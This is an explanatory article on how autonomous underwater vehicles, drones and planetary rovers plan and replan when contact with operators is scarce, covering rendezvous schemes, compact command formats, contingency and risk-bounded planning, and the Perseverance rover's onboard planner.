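A vehicle loses little by contacting its operators when it has to surface anyway. In *Advancing Multi-Vehicle Deployments in Oceanographic Field Experiments*, Ferreira, Costa and colleagues describe a trial off the Azores in July 2015, in which two AUVs measured the water around sperm whales. One went twice around a square with 400-metre sides, while the other followed an 800-metre square around it. Both surfaced at the corners to correct their position by GPS, which does not work under water, and to try to report by satellite.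 The corners were therefore good places for the operators to step in.

A vehicle that cannot surface, or that works with others, may need a meeting place. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019) describes Veronika Yordanova's method for mine-hunting AUVs, which sets new meeting points during the mission. The vehicles share what they have found and divide up the remaining work, and an operator can check on them regularly. In one example, a vehicle went back to inspect known targets while two others searched new ground. However, Hamilton and colleagues point out that the vehicles spend time and energy travelling to the meeting and have no guaranteed contact in between.

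When there are several robots, only one has to bring the group's information to the operator. In *FlyKites* (2025), the robots meet in pairs, and the pairs form a ring so that information eventually reaches every robot. Before two robots part, they agree on their next meeting and work out whether one of them must return to the operator first. *BodyGuards* (2026) uses a similar scheme, but its robots also adapt their exploration between meetings, because new discoveries can make the plan from the last meeting inefficient.

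When robots miss a meeting, the method in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) schedules another a fixed time later. Whenever a robot needs a new destination, it checks whether a meeting is due soon and favours the teammate it has been out of touch with longest. If it can't find a workable route that includes the meeting, it keeps exploring. A missed meeting therefore somewhat reduces coordination but does not leave the robot waiting at the meeting point.

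Sometimes a small change of position or timing is enough to get a message through. Hamilton and colleagues mention systems that hold a message until the vehicles' planned tracks bring them closer together, and others that move some vehicles to improve the network. An AUV might also try another depth before abandoning the link. This only works if the acoustic model predicts roughly where the signal will get through.

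It also helps to plan contact for the points where one party needs something from the other. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) tested a mining robot, Stinger, that a robotic arm puts in place and then triggers. In one test, the Wi-Fi went off just after Stinger was triggered. Stinger still did the routine work of positioning its legs, and waited for the network only when it had to report that it had finished.

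Pinto's *Mixed-Initiative Planning of Networked Vehicle Systems* (2017) applies the same idea to the end of a mission. His planner for a group of AUVs produces only plans that end where the vehicles can reach the base station. He also suggests that a vehicle that fails midway and has nothing left to do should return to such a place for new goals. Otherwise it might sit on the seabed in working order, out of range of anyone who could give it a task.

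### What to send when only a few bits fit

Once contact is possible, the vehicle and operator have to decide what to say. *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (2026) distinguishes the potential value of information to the team from its value in practice. The message may not arrive, the receiver may be unable to decode or use it, and sending it may reveal the sender's position. Information can also go out of date. Hamilton and colleagues describe a method that plans an AUV's route to deliver the most valuable data before its deadline.

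A good question from the AUV at the net contains the few facts that could change the answer, such as the size of the obstacle and the remaining battery charge. If the AUV has worked out four options, the operator can choose one by sending two bits. But if none of the four is right, the operator needs a richer set of commands.

*NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a message format for sending new tasks to a small AUV built at the University of Florida. Operators describe each task as a standard pattern with a few numbers attached. Four bits select one of up to 16 patterns, such as a circle, a spiral or the parallel tracks of a survey. Up to six numbers of eight bits each give details such as speed, depth and track spacing, for a total of 52 bits. Padding and error correction, which can repair any two wrong bits, bring the total to 72, and markers at the start and end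 bring it to 100.

A 100-bit command takes one second to send at 100 bits per second, so it would suit even a slow acoustic modem. However, it gives the operator only coarse control. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so if the scale for track length ran from zero to 2 km, the operator could set it only in steps of about 8 metres. The operator also cannot use the format to request anything that has no pattern, such as "look at the odd object again from the other side".

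Abdullah and colleagues designed the format for a magnetoelectric antenna, which sends very low-frequency signals through water. They cite earlier tests that reached 36 kbit/s and a range of 730 metres. They allow 1 millisecond for sending a command, but by their own figures, 100 bits at 36 kbit/s would take 2.8 milliseconds. The difference would hardly matter to an operator, who needs much longer to choose a command.

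They tested the system's response in a simulator with three tasks: mapping a shipwreck, inspecting an underwater wellhead and patrolling a submerged data centre. Decoding a command took 0.027 milliseconds. The paper's main figure for switching to a new task, below 50 milliseconds, is the planning time divided by the number of waypoints. Planning a square with four waypoints took as little as 26 milliseconds in total, while a circle with 36 took up to 1.62 seconds. The simulation ran on a desktop-class processor, so the AUV's own small computer might be slower. Even so, a couple of seconds is short compared with the time the AUV needs to turn round.

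None of the commands in these tests travelled through water, which is the more important limit. The researchers fed commands directly into the software, both in the simulation and in a tank, where the AUV changed depth in about 5 seconds and then stayed within 3 cm of its target. In trials in freshwater springs, the AUV ran scripts stored on board. The tests are therefore good evidence that a vehicle can act on a 100-bit instruction, but they didn't measure how often such an instruction would reach it.

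### Keeping two plans consistent

People on the ship who know only a vehicle's original plan might send a command that no longer makes sense, or schedule a second vehicle around a survey that the first has not started. Constantly exchanging full plans would prevent these mistakes but needs a good communication link.

In the Azores trial, a planner on the ship, EUROPtus, sent each AUV an objective, such as a survey around a whale's last known position, and software on the AUV planned how to carry it out. Pinto, who worked on the system, explains that the ship's plan specifies results, such as finishing a survey within a certain time, but not the individual actions. The AUV can therefore adjust its route without invalidating the ship's plan.

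EUROPtus also has to handle reports that arrive late. If a message shows that an AUV started work an hour ago, the planner records the start at the time it happened, not the time the message arrived. If the report matches the plan, nothing else changes. If it conflicts, the planner goes back through its earlier decisions until it finds a plan that fits. This is quick as long as reports arrive in roughly the right order, because only recent decisions are affected. During the trial, some position messages carried wrong times, probably because of badly set clocks. The planner had to undo much more than usual, but it recovered in less than three seconds.

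Before it sends a command, the planner checks that the necessary conditions are confirmed. A joint survey could start only if both AUVs had reported that they were free and the whale sighting was no more than 30 minutes old. If a report was missing, the planner postponed the survey, and if it could not postpone any further, it looked for another plan. This prevents commands based on guesses, but it also delays the survey when an AUV is free and its report is lost, so both AUVs might sit idle while the sighting goes out of date.

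During the silent periods, the operators could also watch a simulated copy of each AUV. The ship gave the copy the same commands as the real AUV and corrected its position whenever a report came in. The simulation showed where each AUV ought to be, but it assumed ideal conditions. If a real AUV was stuck in a net, its copy would keep going round the square until the next report came in or somebody noticed that a report was overdue.

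Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the planner coped well with late observations, but they consider its inability to ask for missing information a shortcoming. When a confirmation was missing, it could only postpone or replan. They suggest that a future version could poll the vehicle or ask the operator, so that a late report alone would not make it change the plan.

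## Plans with alternatives and risk limits prepared in advance

An operator may not answer even a well-timed question. The vehicle can still use the operator's judgement if people write it into the plan before departure. They can say what each goal is worth, how much charge to keep for the trip home, and what to do if a drive takes too long. The form of the plan determines how much of this guidance the vehicle can use.

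### Four kinds of stored plan

A fixed sequence lists actions and their times. Sojourner, the small rover that NASA's Pathfinder mission took to Mars in 1997, worked from such lists. Mars Pathfinder's *Past Rover Operations* (1997) gives the plan for Martian days 45 to 47. The rover would set off towards a rock called Shark at 09:40 local time, photograph it at 09:51 and begin an experiment at 12:01. The entry for the next morning reads "No uplink day", so the list had to last until the day after that. A rover that follows such a list strictly by the clock will take the photograph before it arrives if the drive takes 15 minutes instead of 11.

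A sequence with flexible timing fixes the order of the actions but gives each one a range of permitted start times. Umbrico's thesis *Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* treats some events as outside the vehicle's control and examines whether the vehicle can complete the plan however those events turn out. Suppose a rover has to drive to a rock and photograph it while it is sunlit, which it will be until 10:15. The drive takes 10 to 25 minutes and the photograph takes 5. If the rover leaves by 09:45, it will finish in time even if the drive takes the full 25 minutes. If it leaves at 09:50, it will succeed only if the drive takes 20 minutes or less. The Perseverance rover already uses flexible timing on Mars.

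A contingency plan can include a branch for when the battery is too low for the next action, a problem that changing the start times cannot fix. A policy goes further by assigning an action to every state its designers anticipated, such as every combination of position, time and charge. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) calculates one for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where some ground never gets sunlight. For any feasible starting state, the policy gives the moves most likely to bring the rover to safety with enough charge left. If a fault delays the rover for hours, the rover looks up the action for its new state.

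| Kind of plan | What people fix | What the vehicle determines | If a drive takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Actions and times | Nothing | It acts too early or stops |
| Flexible timing | Actions, order and permitted times | When to start each action | It starts the next action later |
| Contingency plan | A main plan, branches and their conditions | Which condition holds | It takes a shorter branch |
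| Policy | An action for every anticipated state | Which state it is in | It looks up the action for the new time and charge |

Wang, Russino and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization*, estimated how much a spacecraft loses by following a fixed sequence of tasks. They modelled a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa that would be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours, and assumed that one task in ten fails. A sequence that stops at its first failure completes about ten tasks on average. If the lander instead waits for help from Earth after each failure, it waits about ten times per 100 tasks. Under their assumptions, delaying or retrying tasks would remove three of those waits, and replanning on board would remove about four more. In 50 simulations of each approach, scientific return was generally lowest with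 the fixed sequence, higher when tasks could be delayed or retried, and highest when the lander could also replan. The size of these differences depends on the assumed failure rates, so it is less well supported than the ranking.

### The Mars rover problem

*Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2002), from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains why it is hard to plan for a rover that typically receives one command upload a day and needs a plan of about a hundred actions. The time and energy a drive will take are uncertain because the wheels slip and sink by different amounts on different soil. Most planning methods of the time assumed that an action had a few distinct outcomes, such as success or failure, but a drive can use any amount of time and energy within a range. A small overrun in the morning may rule out an experiment in the afternoon.

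The paper estimates that the Pathfinder rover did nothing for 40% to 75% of its time because plans failed, but it doesn't show the calculation. Five of its six authors later co-wrote *Incremental Contingency Planning* (Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues), which cites the rover's telemetry logs but says only that the rover was idle for a "substantial" part of its life. It attributes the idle time to overcautious sequences as well as failed plans. The percentages are therefore a rough guide, and failures probably did not cause all of the idle time.

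Both causes are hard to reduce together, because a plan with more slack fails less often but also attempts less. In an example from Bresina and colleagues, a rover approaches a target, digs, backs away and takes spectral images worth 100 points. If the rover starts at 13:45, this plan earns 32 points on average, but the score can range from 0 to 100 depending on how long the earlier steps take. A planner that assumes the worst case would replace the spectral images with a photograph that always earns 10 points. If the plan instead branches after the rover backs away, the rover can check the time before choosing between the spectral images and the photograph.

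The rover could also make a new plan when something goes wrong, but Bresina and colleagues list three difficulties with relying on that alone. First, space computers are slow. Wang and colleagues put Perseverance's processor at less than a thousandth of the speed of a 2016 desktop chip. Second, people on Earth must approve risky actions beforehand. Third, some alternatives need preparation, such as warming up a backup system, and it may be too late to start once the fault appears.

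### A plan that branches on the battery

The survey AUV can illustrate the value of a branch. In this invented example, it finishes its survey with 60, 50 or 35 percent of its charge left, depending on the current. A preset limit requires it to keep 30 percent for the trip home. It has time for one more target, either a wreck worth 100 points or a pipeline worth 60.

The pipeline task always uses 10 percent of the battery. The wreck inspection has a 30 percent chance of using 20 percent or less, and an 80 percent chance of using 30 percent or less. If the AUV reaches its reserve before it finishes the inspection, it returns with nothing from the wreck.

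| Charge after the survey | Probability | Expected value of the wreck | Expected value of the pipeline | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 80 | 60 | Wreck |
| 50% | 0.4 | 30 | 60 | Pipeline |
| 35% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Go home |

Always trying the wreck is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 44 points. Always going to the pipeline when there is enough charge is worth 48. In the branching plan, the wreck branch contributes 0.4 × 80 = 32 points, the pipeline branch 0.4 × 60 = 24 and the trip home nothing, for a total of 56.

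Dearden and colleagues give a general formula for what a branch adds to a main plan:

$$\text{Gain} = \int_0^\infty P(r)\,\max\{0,\;V_b(r) - V_m(r)\}\,dr$$

where *P(r)* is the probability density of having an amount *r* of the resource left at the branch point, and $V_b$ and $V_m$ are the values of the branch and of the rest of the main plan. If the wreck is the main plan, the pipeline branch helps only at 50 percent charge, where it gains 30 points. That happens with probability 0.4, so the gain is 12 points, which is the difference between 44 and 56.

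A branch's position matters as much as its content, and this one belongs between the survey and the wreck inspection. Before the survey, the AUV's charge would still be uncertain, so a choice made then could do no better than 48 points. An earlier method for scheduling telescopes added branches wherever the schedule was most likely to fail. For the AUV, that is during the wreck inspection, when a branch would be useless because the spare charge has already gone.

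People shape the plan by setting the point values and the reserve. If they had valued the pipeline at 25 points instead of 60, the AUV would try the wreck at 50 percent charge as well, and would come back with nothing 70 percent of the time.

### Why the branches multiply

One decision with three branches is easy to check, but ten in a row give 59,049 possible paths. A hundred actions with only two outcomes each give about 10³⁰, and real outcomes vary continuously. The choice of goals multiplies the possibilities, since 20 goals can form more than a million subsets. Bresina and colleagues found the best policy for their small example by dividing time into 420 steps and energy into 200, which gave about 2.7 million states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions, so they considered the method impractical for a real day's work.

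Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues, in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*, avoid most of this work with an algorithm called HAO\*. The scientists give it more goals than the rover can achieve, with a value for each. It then builds a policy whose choice of goals depends on how much time and energy remain. The search goes as follows:

1. It starts from the rover's actual situation and works forward, dropping any line of action that would exhaust the time or energy.
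2. It groups together all situations that differ only in time and energy, for instance those in which the rover has studied the same rocks. Within each group, it divides the possible amounts of time and energy into blocks, each with its own best action.
3. For situations it has not yet examined, it uses an optimistic estimate, roughly the total value of all goals the rover could still achieve.
4. It extends the plan that looks best, updates the estimates, and stops when the best plan has no unexamined parts left. An option that looks worse even on the optimistic estimate needs no further work.

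In one test, a rover stood beside a rock worth 10 points, and another worth 20 was some distance away. The best policy was to study the near rock if the rover had little time and energy, go to the far one if it had more, and do both if it had plenty. Even for this small problem, the algorithm needed 3,476 blocks to describe how the expected value depended on time and energy.

The largest test came from a 2004 NASA demonstration with a prototype rover called K9, and had 11 locations and 6 goals. The planning model used 51 yes-or-no facts, which allow 2.3 × 10¹⁵ combinations, but the rover could reach only 22,866 of them with the time and energy available. HAO\* created 4,321, and the best policy needed 44. A small battery therefore makes planning easier by ruling out most possible futures. On the two largest problems, a nearly exhaustive search took so long that the researchers had to stop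 it.

HAO\* assumes that the available time and energy can only decrease. A rover that recharges from the Sun can return to an earlier state, so planning for it requires a different kind of search. The tests were run in simulation. Dropping a goal mid-mission, after the goals or the vehicle have changed, is a separate problem.

Operators have to understand and simulate a plan before they send it, often within hours, so they cannot handle thousands of branches, though a computer may be able to. Dearden and colleagues therefore start with a plan that has no branches and keep adding the most valuable branch until the plan is good enough or time runs out, which does not guarantee the best plan. Meuleau and Smith, in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, look for the best plan with at most a set number of branches. Both approaches give up some expected value for a plan that people can read,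 and leave events the plan does not cover to replanning or a fallback behaviour.

### Limits on the total risk

Expected value is a poor guide when a plan could lose the vehicle. If enough points are at stake, a plan with a one-in-five chance of losing the AUV could still score best. Designers can instead limit the probability of failure and look for the best plan within that limit. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) does this for a solar-powered rover, which should visit as many interesting places as possible while keeping its chance of mission failure below a set limit. Planners often treat the limit as a risk budget. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) explains that they divide this budget among the plan's separate constraints.

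*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk budget to a drone that has to visit a set of points. A ground vehicle carries the drone, releases it for a flight, collects it somewhere else and recharges it on the way to the next release. The mission fails if either vehicle takes longer to reach the collection point than the drone's battery allows. The user sets the acceptable risk $p_r$ for the whole mission.

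The software first finds a short route through all the points, then cuts it into flights. It estimates each flight's chance of success from the mean and variance of the travel times, using a normal distribution. If the battery lasts 600 seconds and a flight takes 540 on average with a standard deviation of 30, the limit is two standard deviations away and the drone has a 97.7 percent chance of finishing in time. Shortening the flight to 510 seconds raises this to 99.9 percent. The software keeps increasing the number of flights until

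$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \;\ge\; 1 - p_r$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that both vehicles complete flight *i* in time. Multiplying the chances is correct only if the flights are independent. The proof also requires travel times with an upper bound, and a risk limit low enough that the normal distribution overstates the danger.

When wind delays the drone, the software replans the next few flights and leaves the later ones alone. It divides the required success probability by the chances of those later flights. Suppose the user allows a total risk of 5 percent, and two later legs have success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. The rest of the mission must then succeed with a probability of at least

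$$\frac{0.95}{0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 0.979$$

That leaves about 2.1 percent of risk for all the other legs. If three legs share it equally, each must succeed with a probability of about 0.993. If the forecast worsens and the 0.98 leg falls to 0.96, the other legs together must succeed with a probability above 0.999, so the software would have to shorten some flights or change the later leg too.

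Fowler and colleagues say that the risk bound holds whenever the software replans. This is true for the legs still to be flown, but the formula leaves out those the drone has already completed. Suppose the drone completes a leg with a 1 percent risk and the software then plans the remainder right up to the 5 percent limit. Measured from departure, the mission's risk was 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or nearly 6 percent. Users who want no more than one mission in 20 to fail would need software that also counts the risk of completed legs.

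### How PRO-SPECT performed

The researchers generated ten random layouts each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 points in a square with 4 km sides. They made a plan for each layout and ran it 1,000 times with random travel times, without replanning. They did the same with RSPECT, an earlier method that uses a fixed safety margin. The table gives the lowest and highest average failure rates across the four sizes.

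| Risk limit | PRO-SPECT failures | RSPECT failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01–0.2% | 0–0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6–1.8% | 2.5–2.9% |
| 20% | 0.6–2.4% | 4–15% |
| 50% | 3–11% | 49–90% |

PRO-SPECT stayed far below every limit, probably because it can reduce risk only by adding a whole flight, which often makes the plan much safer than necessary. The fixed margin exceeded its limit only when that limit was 50 percent, a risk few operators would accept. PRO-SPECT's missions were up to 10 percent shorter, but planning for 100 points took about 47 minutes, or five and a half minutes with parallel processing. RSPECT took half a second.

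In another test with a 10 percent limit, the software replanned after every point. Only one of 1,000 missions (0.1 percent) failed, compared with 0.6 to 2 percent without replanning. Average mission time hardly changed.

Fowler and colleagues also ran ten missions in a more detailed simulation with wind, and in one of them a flight exceeded the battery limit. They count this as meeting the 10 percent target, but with so few missions, the true failure rate could plausibly be from below 1 percent to over 40 percent.

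The simulated wind was similar at neighbouring points, so the travel times were not independent. Fowler and colleagues expect this to make their estimate conservative, but within a single flight it should make it too optimistic. If five legs each have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the standard deviation of their total is 22 seconds when the delays are independent and 50 seconds when the same wind slows them all. For a flight that averages 540 seconds, this lowers the chance of finishing within the 600-second limit from 99.6 to 88 percent. The assumption that travel times are independent is probably the weakest part of the guarantee in real weather.

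### What the designers did not foresee

A calculated risk can be too low if the model's assumptions are wrong. The plan for the shadowed parts of the Moon assumes that faults occur at a known, constant average rate and that each takes a fixed time to resolve. Suppose a crossing lasts 10 hours, the designers expect a fault every 20 hours on average, and the battery can cover two delays. The chance of three or more faults is then 1.4 percent. If faults actually occur every 10 hours on average, the chance is 8 percent. The rover would then be taking more than five times the risk that people had approved, even though it was following its policy correctly.

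*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) lists four assumptions of standard contingency planning that fail in maintenance work on the Moon. The first is that the planner's initial information is correct, but records go out of date. The second is that actions always work, but a robot's grip may slip. The third is that observations take no time, but asking ground control a question takes time. The fourth is that the vehicle can recover from any state, but a rover cannot repair a damaged connector.

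Better models can remove some of these errors. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A rover can reduce the first, which comes from ignorance, by gathering data. The second comes from disturbances that remain however much the rover observes, so two drives over seemingly identical ground can turn out differently. A policy can allow for both kinds only if the model includes them.

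*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) states that in unknown surroundings it may be impossible to verify beforehand that a plan will always stay within its limits. The software it describes checks during the mission instead, and constructs backup routes to places where the vehicle can renew what it has used up. In a simulation, the position estimate of an aircraft without satellite navigation became less certain until the aircraft reached a known landmark. This approach protects the vehicle against more surprises than a fixed set of branches does, but the designers still decide which quantities the software tracks.

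The survey AUV's plan tracks only the battery. If the battery reads 60 percent, the plan sends the AUV towards the wreck with a calculated 80 percent chance of success, even if a fishing net lies between the survey area and the wreck.

Sojourner had a stored plan for losing contact. JPL's *Mars Pathfinder winds down after phenomenal mission* reports that the rover went into its contingency mode on 6 October 1997, before it could begin a planned 50-metre trip around its lander. A month later, the team thought the rover was probably circling near the lander and trying to communicate. The lander, its only relay to Earth, had also stopped responding.

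## Revising a schedule on board: the Perseverance rover

If a rover's own software can rearrange its day, operators do not need to store a branch for every late drive or cold morning. NASA's Perseverance has regularly used such software, called the onboard planner, since 5 October 2023. People on Earth still choose the activities. The planner determines when each one starts, when the rover sleeps and when it heats its motors, and it leaves out activities that no longer fit. Separate software steers the rover around rocks. The planner also does not draft routes. The AI model Claude did that on Earth for the drive in December 2025.

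### Why fixed start times waste time and energy

Before October 2023, Perseverance followed a fixed sequence, as earlier Mars rovers had. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) explains that this "master sequence" set the times of naps and heating as well as activities. Operators deliberately overestimated durations so that one overrun would not cancel later activities. They left enough margin to keep such cancellations below one plan in 100, according to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022). This left the rover idle when activities finished early. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on the Curiosity rover took on average 28 percent less time than predicted.

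Waiting also uses energy. The rover's generator supplies power constantly, but the computer alone uses more than that while awake, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. The generator weakens with age, so the rover has less energy to spare for waiting each year.

Planners had flown before Perseverance, on simpler missions. Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space One probe for a total of about 48 hours over two periods in 1999. A planner called CASPER began as a six-month trial on the Earth Observing One satellite and then ran the satellite's normal operations for more than a decade. It also flew on IPEX, a very small satellite, for about 14 months. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) also mentions a September 2019 test of another planner, MEXEC, on the ASTERIA satellite, and describes Perseverance as much more complex and valuable than these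 spacecraft. The rover's surroundings are also less regular than an orbit, and its drives are harder to predict than most satellite operations.

### What the operators send

Operators upload a file of up to 100 activities. Agrawal and colleagues list what the scheduling software needs to know about each one:

- its priority and expected duration
- the equipment it needs to itself, such as the robotic arm
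- how fast it uses energy and produces data, and its peak power
- the periods in which it may start
- the activities that must come before it, and any state the rover must be in

Other limits, including a minimum battery charge and a maximum power draw, are preset and apply to the whole plan. The planner has to leave out any activity that would break them. For example, operators don't let the battery fall below 40 percent when they plan long drives, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025).

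How operators word a dependency determines how far one failure spreads. Parjan and Gaines describe a test with four activities in a chain, A to D, in which B ran so long that C no longer fitted. When D required C to have finished, the planner dropped D as well, but when D required C to have "finished or not scheduled", D went ahead. The looser wording would suit a drive that should come after a photograph but does not need it, while the stricter one would suit an analysis of a sample the rover must collect first.

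### How the planner builds a schedule

The planner takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it goes through these steps:

1. It works out which times each constraint allows.
2. It keeps only the times that satisfy all of them. If $V_{i,c}$ is the set of times that constraint *c* allows for activity *i*, the possible times are

$$V_i = \bigcap_c V_{i,c}$$

3. It looks for a start within those times that also leaves room for heating, keeps the rover awake when necessary and respects the battery limit.
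4. If it finds one, it places the activity there. Otherwise it leaves the activity out.
5. It moves on to the next activity, and does not move or delete anything it has already placed.

Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm without backtracking. It can miss a schedule that a person would see at once. Suppose two activities each need the arm for an hour. Close-up photographs can start any time from 10:00 to 12:00, but a chemical measurement must start by 10:30. If the photographs have the higher priority, the planner puts them at 10:00, and the measurement no longer fits. Moving the photographs to 11:00 would leave time for the measurement, but the planner never goes back to try it. Operators can get both activities by giving the measurement the higher priority, even if they care more about the photographs.

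A person looking at the finished schedule might not see why the measurement is missing. Agrawal and colleagues built a tool called Crosscheck that finds the reason. It reruns the scheduler with shorter and shorter parts of the priority list until it finds the earliest point at which the activity can't be scheduled. Then it tests the constraints singly, in pairs, in threes and so on, until it finds the smallest combination that leaves no possible time for the activity. In this example, it would show that the measurement fits on its own but not once the arm is reserved for the photographs.

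The designers accepted this weakness because the rover's computer is slow. Trying every order of 20 activities would mean building 2.4 × 10¹⁸ schedules. The planner also shares its processor with about 90 other tasks, some critical to the rover's safety. Reich and Chien give a target of less than 30 seconds for a scheduling run and a cautious estimate of 60 seconds. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports an average of 6 seconds in the first year on Mars.

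### What happens when an activity ends early

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or stops before it should. It also makes one when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected, or when it cancels an activity that it has delayed too long. Engineers call this event-driven rescheduling. It saves computing time because small deviations don't trigger a new run. A timer adds a check every hour while the rover is awake, and a limit keeps the planner from running so often that other software has to wait.

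A second program, the plan controller, handles small deviations. About once a second, it compares the schedule with what the rover is doing. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller "pulls" it forward. If an activity is due but not ready, for instance because a motor is still cold, the controller "pushes" it back. If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels the activity and requests a new schedule.

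Suppose the rover begins an hour-long observation at 10:00 and has a drive scheduled for 11:00. The operators allow the drive to start at any time from 10:30 and want it to continue until 13:00. If the observation takes 28 percent less time than predicted, as the average activity did on Curiosity, it ends just after 10:43.

With a master sequence, the rover would stay awake and idle for almost 17 minutes. With the onboard planner, the controller detects within about a second that the observation has finished and checks whether the drive can begin. If the wheel motors are warm, it starts the drive at about 10:43. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an average speed of about 93 metres per hour for autonomous driving, so the rover can drive about 26 metres further in the extra time. If the motors don't finish warming up until 10:50, the gain falls to 15 metres. If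 no drive follows, the rover can go to sleep 17 minutes sooner and recharge.

Finishing this early also triggers a new schedule. Scheduling takes time, and a schedule that has the rover start an activity at 10:43:13 is useless if it is ready only at 10:43:19. The planner therefore uses a commit window, a short period from the present in which the scheduler may not place a new start. If the window were one minute long, the new schedule could not start anything before 10:44:12. If the scheduler finished in six seconds, the rover would waste the remaining 54 if the plan controller could not pull the next activity forward.

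### What the designers gave up

The commit window has a fixed length. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a model that predicted how long each scheduling run would take, so that the window could be shorter when there was less to schedule. The engineers left the model out of the flight software because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing. That seems sensible, because even if a one-minute window wasted a full minute in each of 16 runs in a day, the loss would be 16 minutes, about the average overestimate for a single hour-long activity. Pulling activities forward also recovers some of that time.

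Heating forced other simplifications. A cold motor takes longer to warm up, so the energy for an activity depends on when it starts. The planner divides the day into blocks, 10 minutes long in Parjan and Gaines's description, and assumes that the temperature stays constant within each. An earlier design solved an equation to find when heating should begin, but the team replaced the equation with a lookup table. Each lookup takes the same time and always returns a result, which helped the engineers prove that every scheduling run ends.

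The planner also considers only the highest-priority activities on the list at any one time. These form the "considered set", and the rest wait until there is room in it. This lets operators upload more activities without slowing each run. However, a short, low-priority activity that would fit a gap in the schedule may miss it because it is not yet in the considered set.

Some of the software's functions will never run on Perseverance. They include choosing between a modest and a more demanding version of the same activity, and extending an activity until time or energy runs out. Waldram says such functions were not useful enough to operators to justify the work of testing them and preparing people to use them.

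Other restrictions protect the rover. According to Gaines, the planner cannot change the times set aside for communication, so a bad schedule should not make the operators miss their next contact. The planner moves the arm and wheels only by starting the same kinds of command sequences that operators used before, and the rover applies the same safety checks to these sequences as to commands from Earth. Designers can therefore give the planner considerable freedom over timing without relying on it to recognise every danger.

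### Testing a schedule that keeps changing

An engineer can simulate a fixed sequence and see roughly what the rover will do. A flexible plan has many possible outcomes, and their number multiplies with each new schedule, as it does with each branch of a contingency plan. Perseverance makes about 16 schedules per Martian day on average, and has made as many as 55.

Teams had tested the planners on Earth Observing One and IPEX largely by running whole scenarios under different conditions. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for the rover, so their team concentrated on testing one capability at a time, such as heating, dependencies or waking up. A tester would set the temperature, or make an activity fail or run over, and check the planner's response against the requirements. Most tests ran in a simulator several times faster than real time. Some used a copy of the flight computer,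 and a few used a nearly identical rover on Earth.

Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests for the first release covered 154 requirements and revealed 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien later counted 35 groups, 182 individual tests and 59 problem reports, compared with six planner anomalies discovered in flight. Heating caused several of the most serious problems, partly because the rover may begin warming a device while asleep and finish after it wakes.

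Testing capabilities separately can miss faults that appear only when several things go wrong together. The team originally intended to look for such faults with formal Monte Carlo tests, which run a plan many times with random variations. It dropped these tests because it had plans and measurements from about 500 Martian days of operations, which it could convert for the new planner. The real plans were probably better evidence about normal days, but they came from a rover that kept to fixed times. Random tests could have combined a cold morning, an overrun and a weak battery in ways that had not yet happened on Mars.

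The mission compensated by giving the planner control gradually. In the first trial on Mars, between May and July 2023, the planner ran the rover for about 30 minutes using dummy activities that moved nothing. The next trial added sleep, heating and communication periods. In the last trial, the planner controlled the rover for a whole Martian day of real work. More than 150 staff took a training course before regular service began.

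In the first release, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but they stayed in order. The second release let the planner reorder them within the operators' limits and add optional ones. Waldram writes that the first release restricted plans too much to make full use of the planner. However, it also meant that for several months, surprises could change the timing of the operators' plan but little else.

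### Results on Mars

Chien and his colleagues have published running totals since the planner entered service. The most recent are rounded figures for December 2025, from a second talk titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien 2026).

| Total since October 2023 | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Martian days covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
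| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | – |
| Activities requested by operators and carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The planner's plans covered 93 percent of the about 702 Martian days between its first day of service and 25 September 2025. No anomaly forced the operators to return to the master sequence. This is good evidence that the planner is reliable enough for daily use, but weaker evidence that it is better than the master sequence, because the mission had a strong reason to work around small faults rather than switch back. Waldram explains that keeping both methods available would have meant extra training, special procedures for switching and more chances of sending a wrong command.

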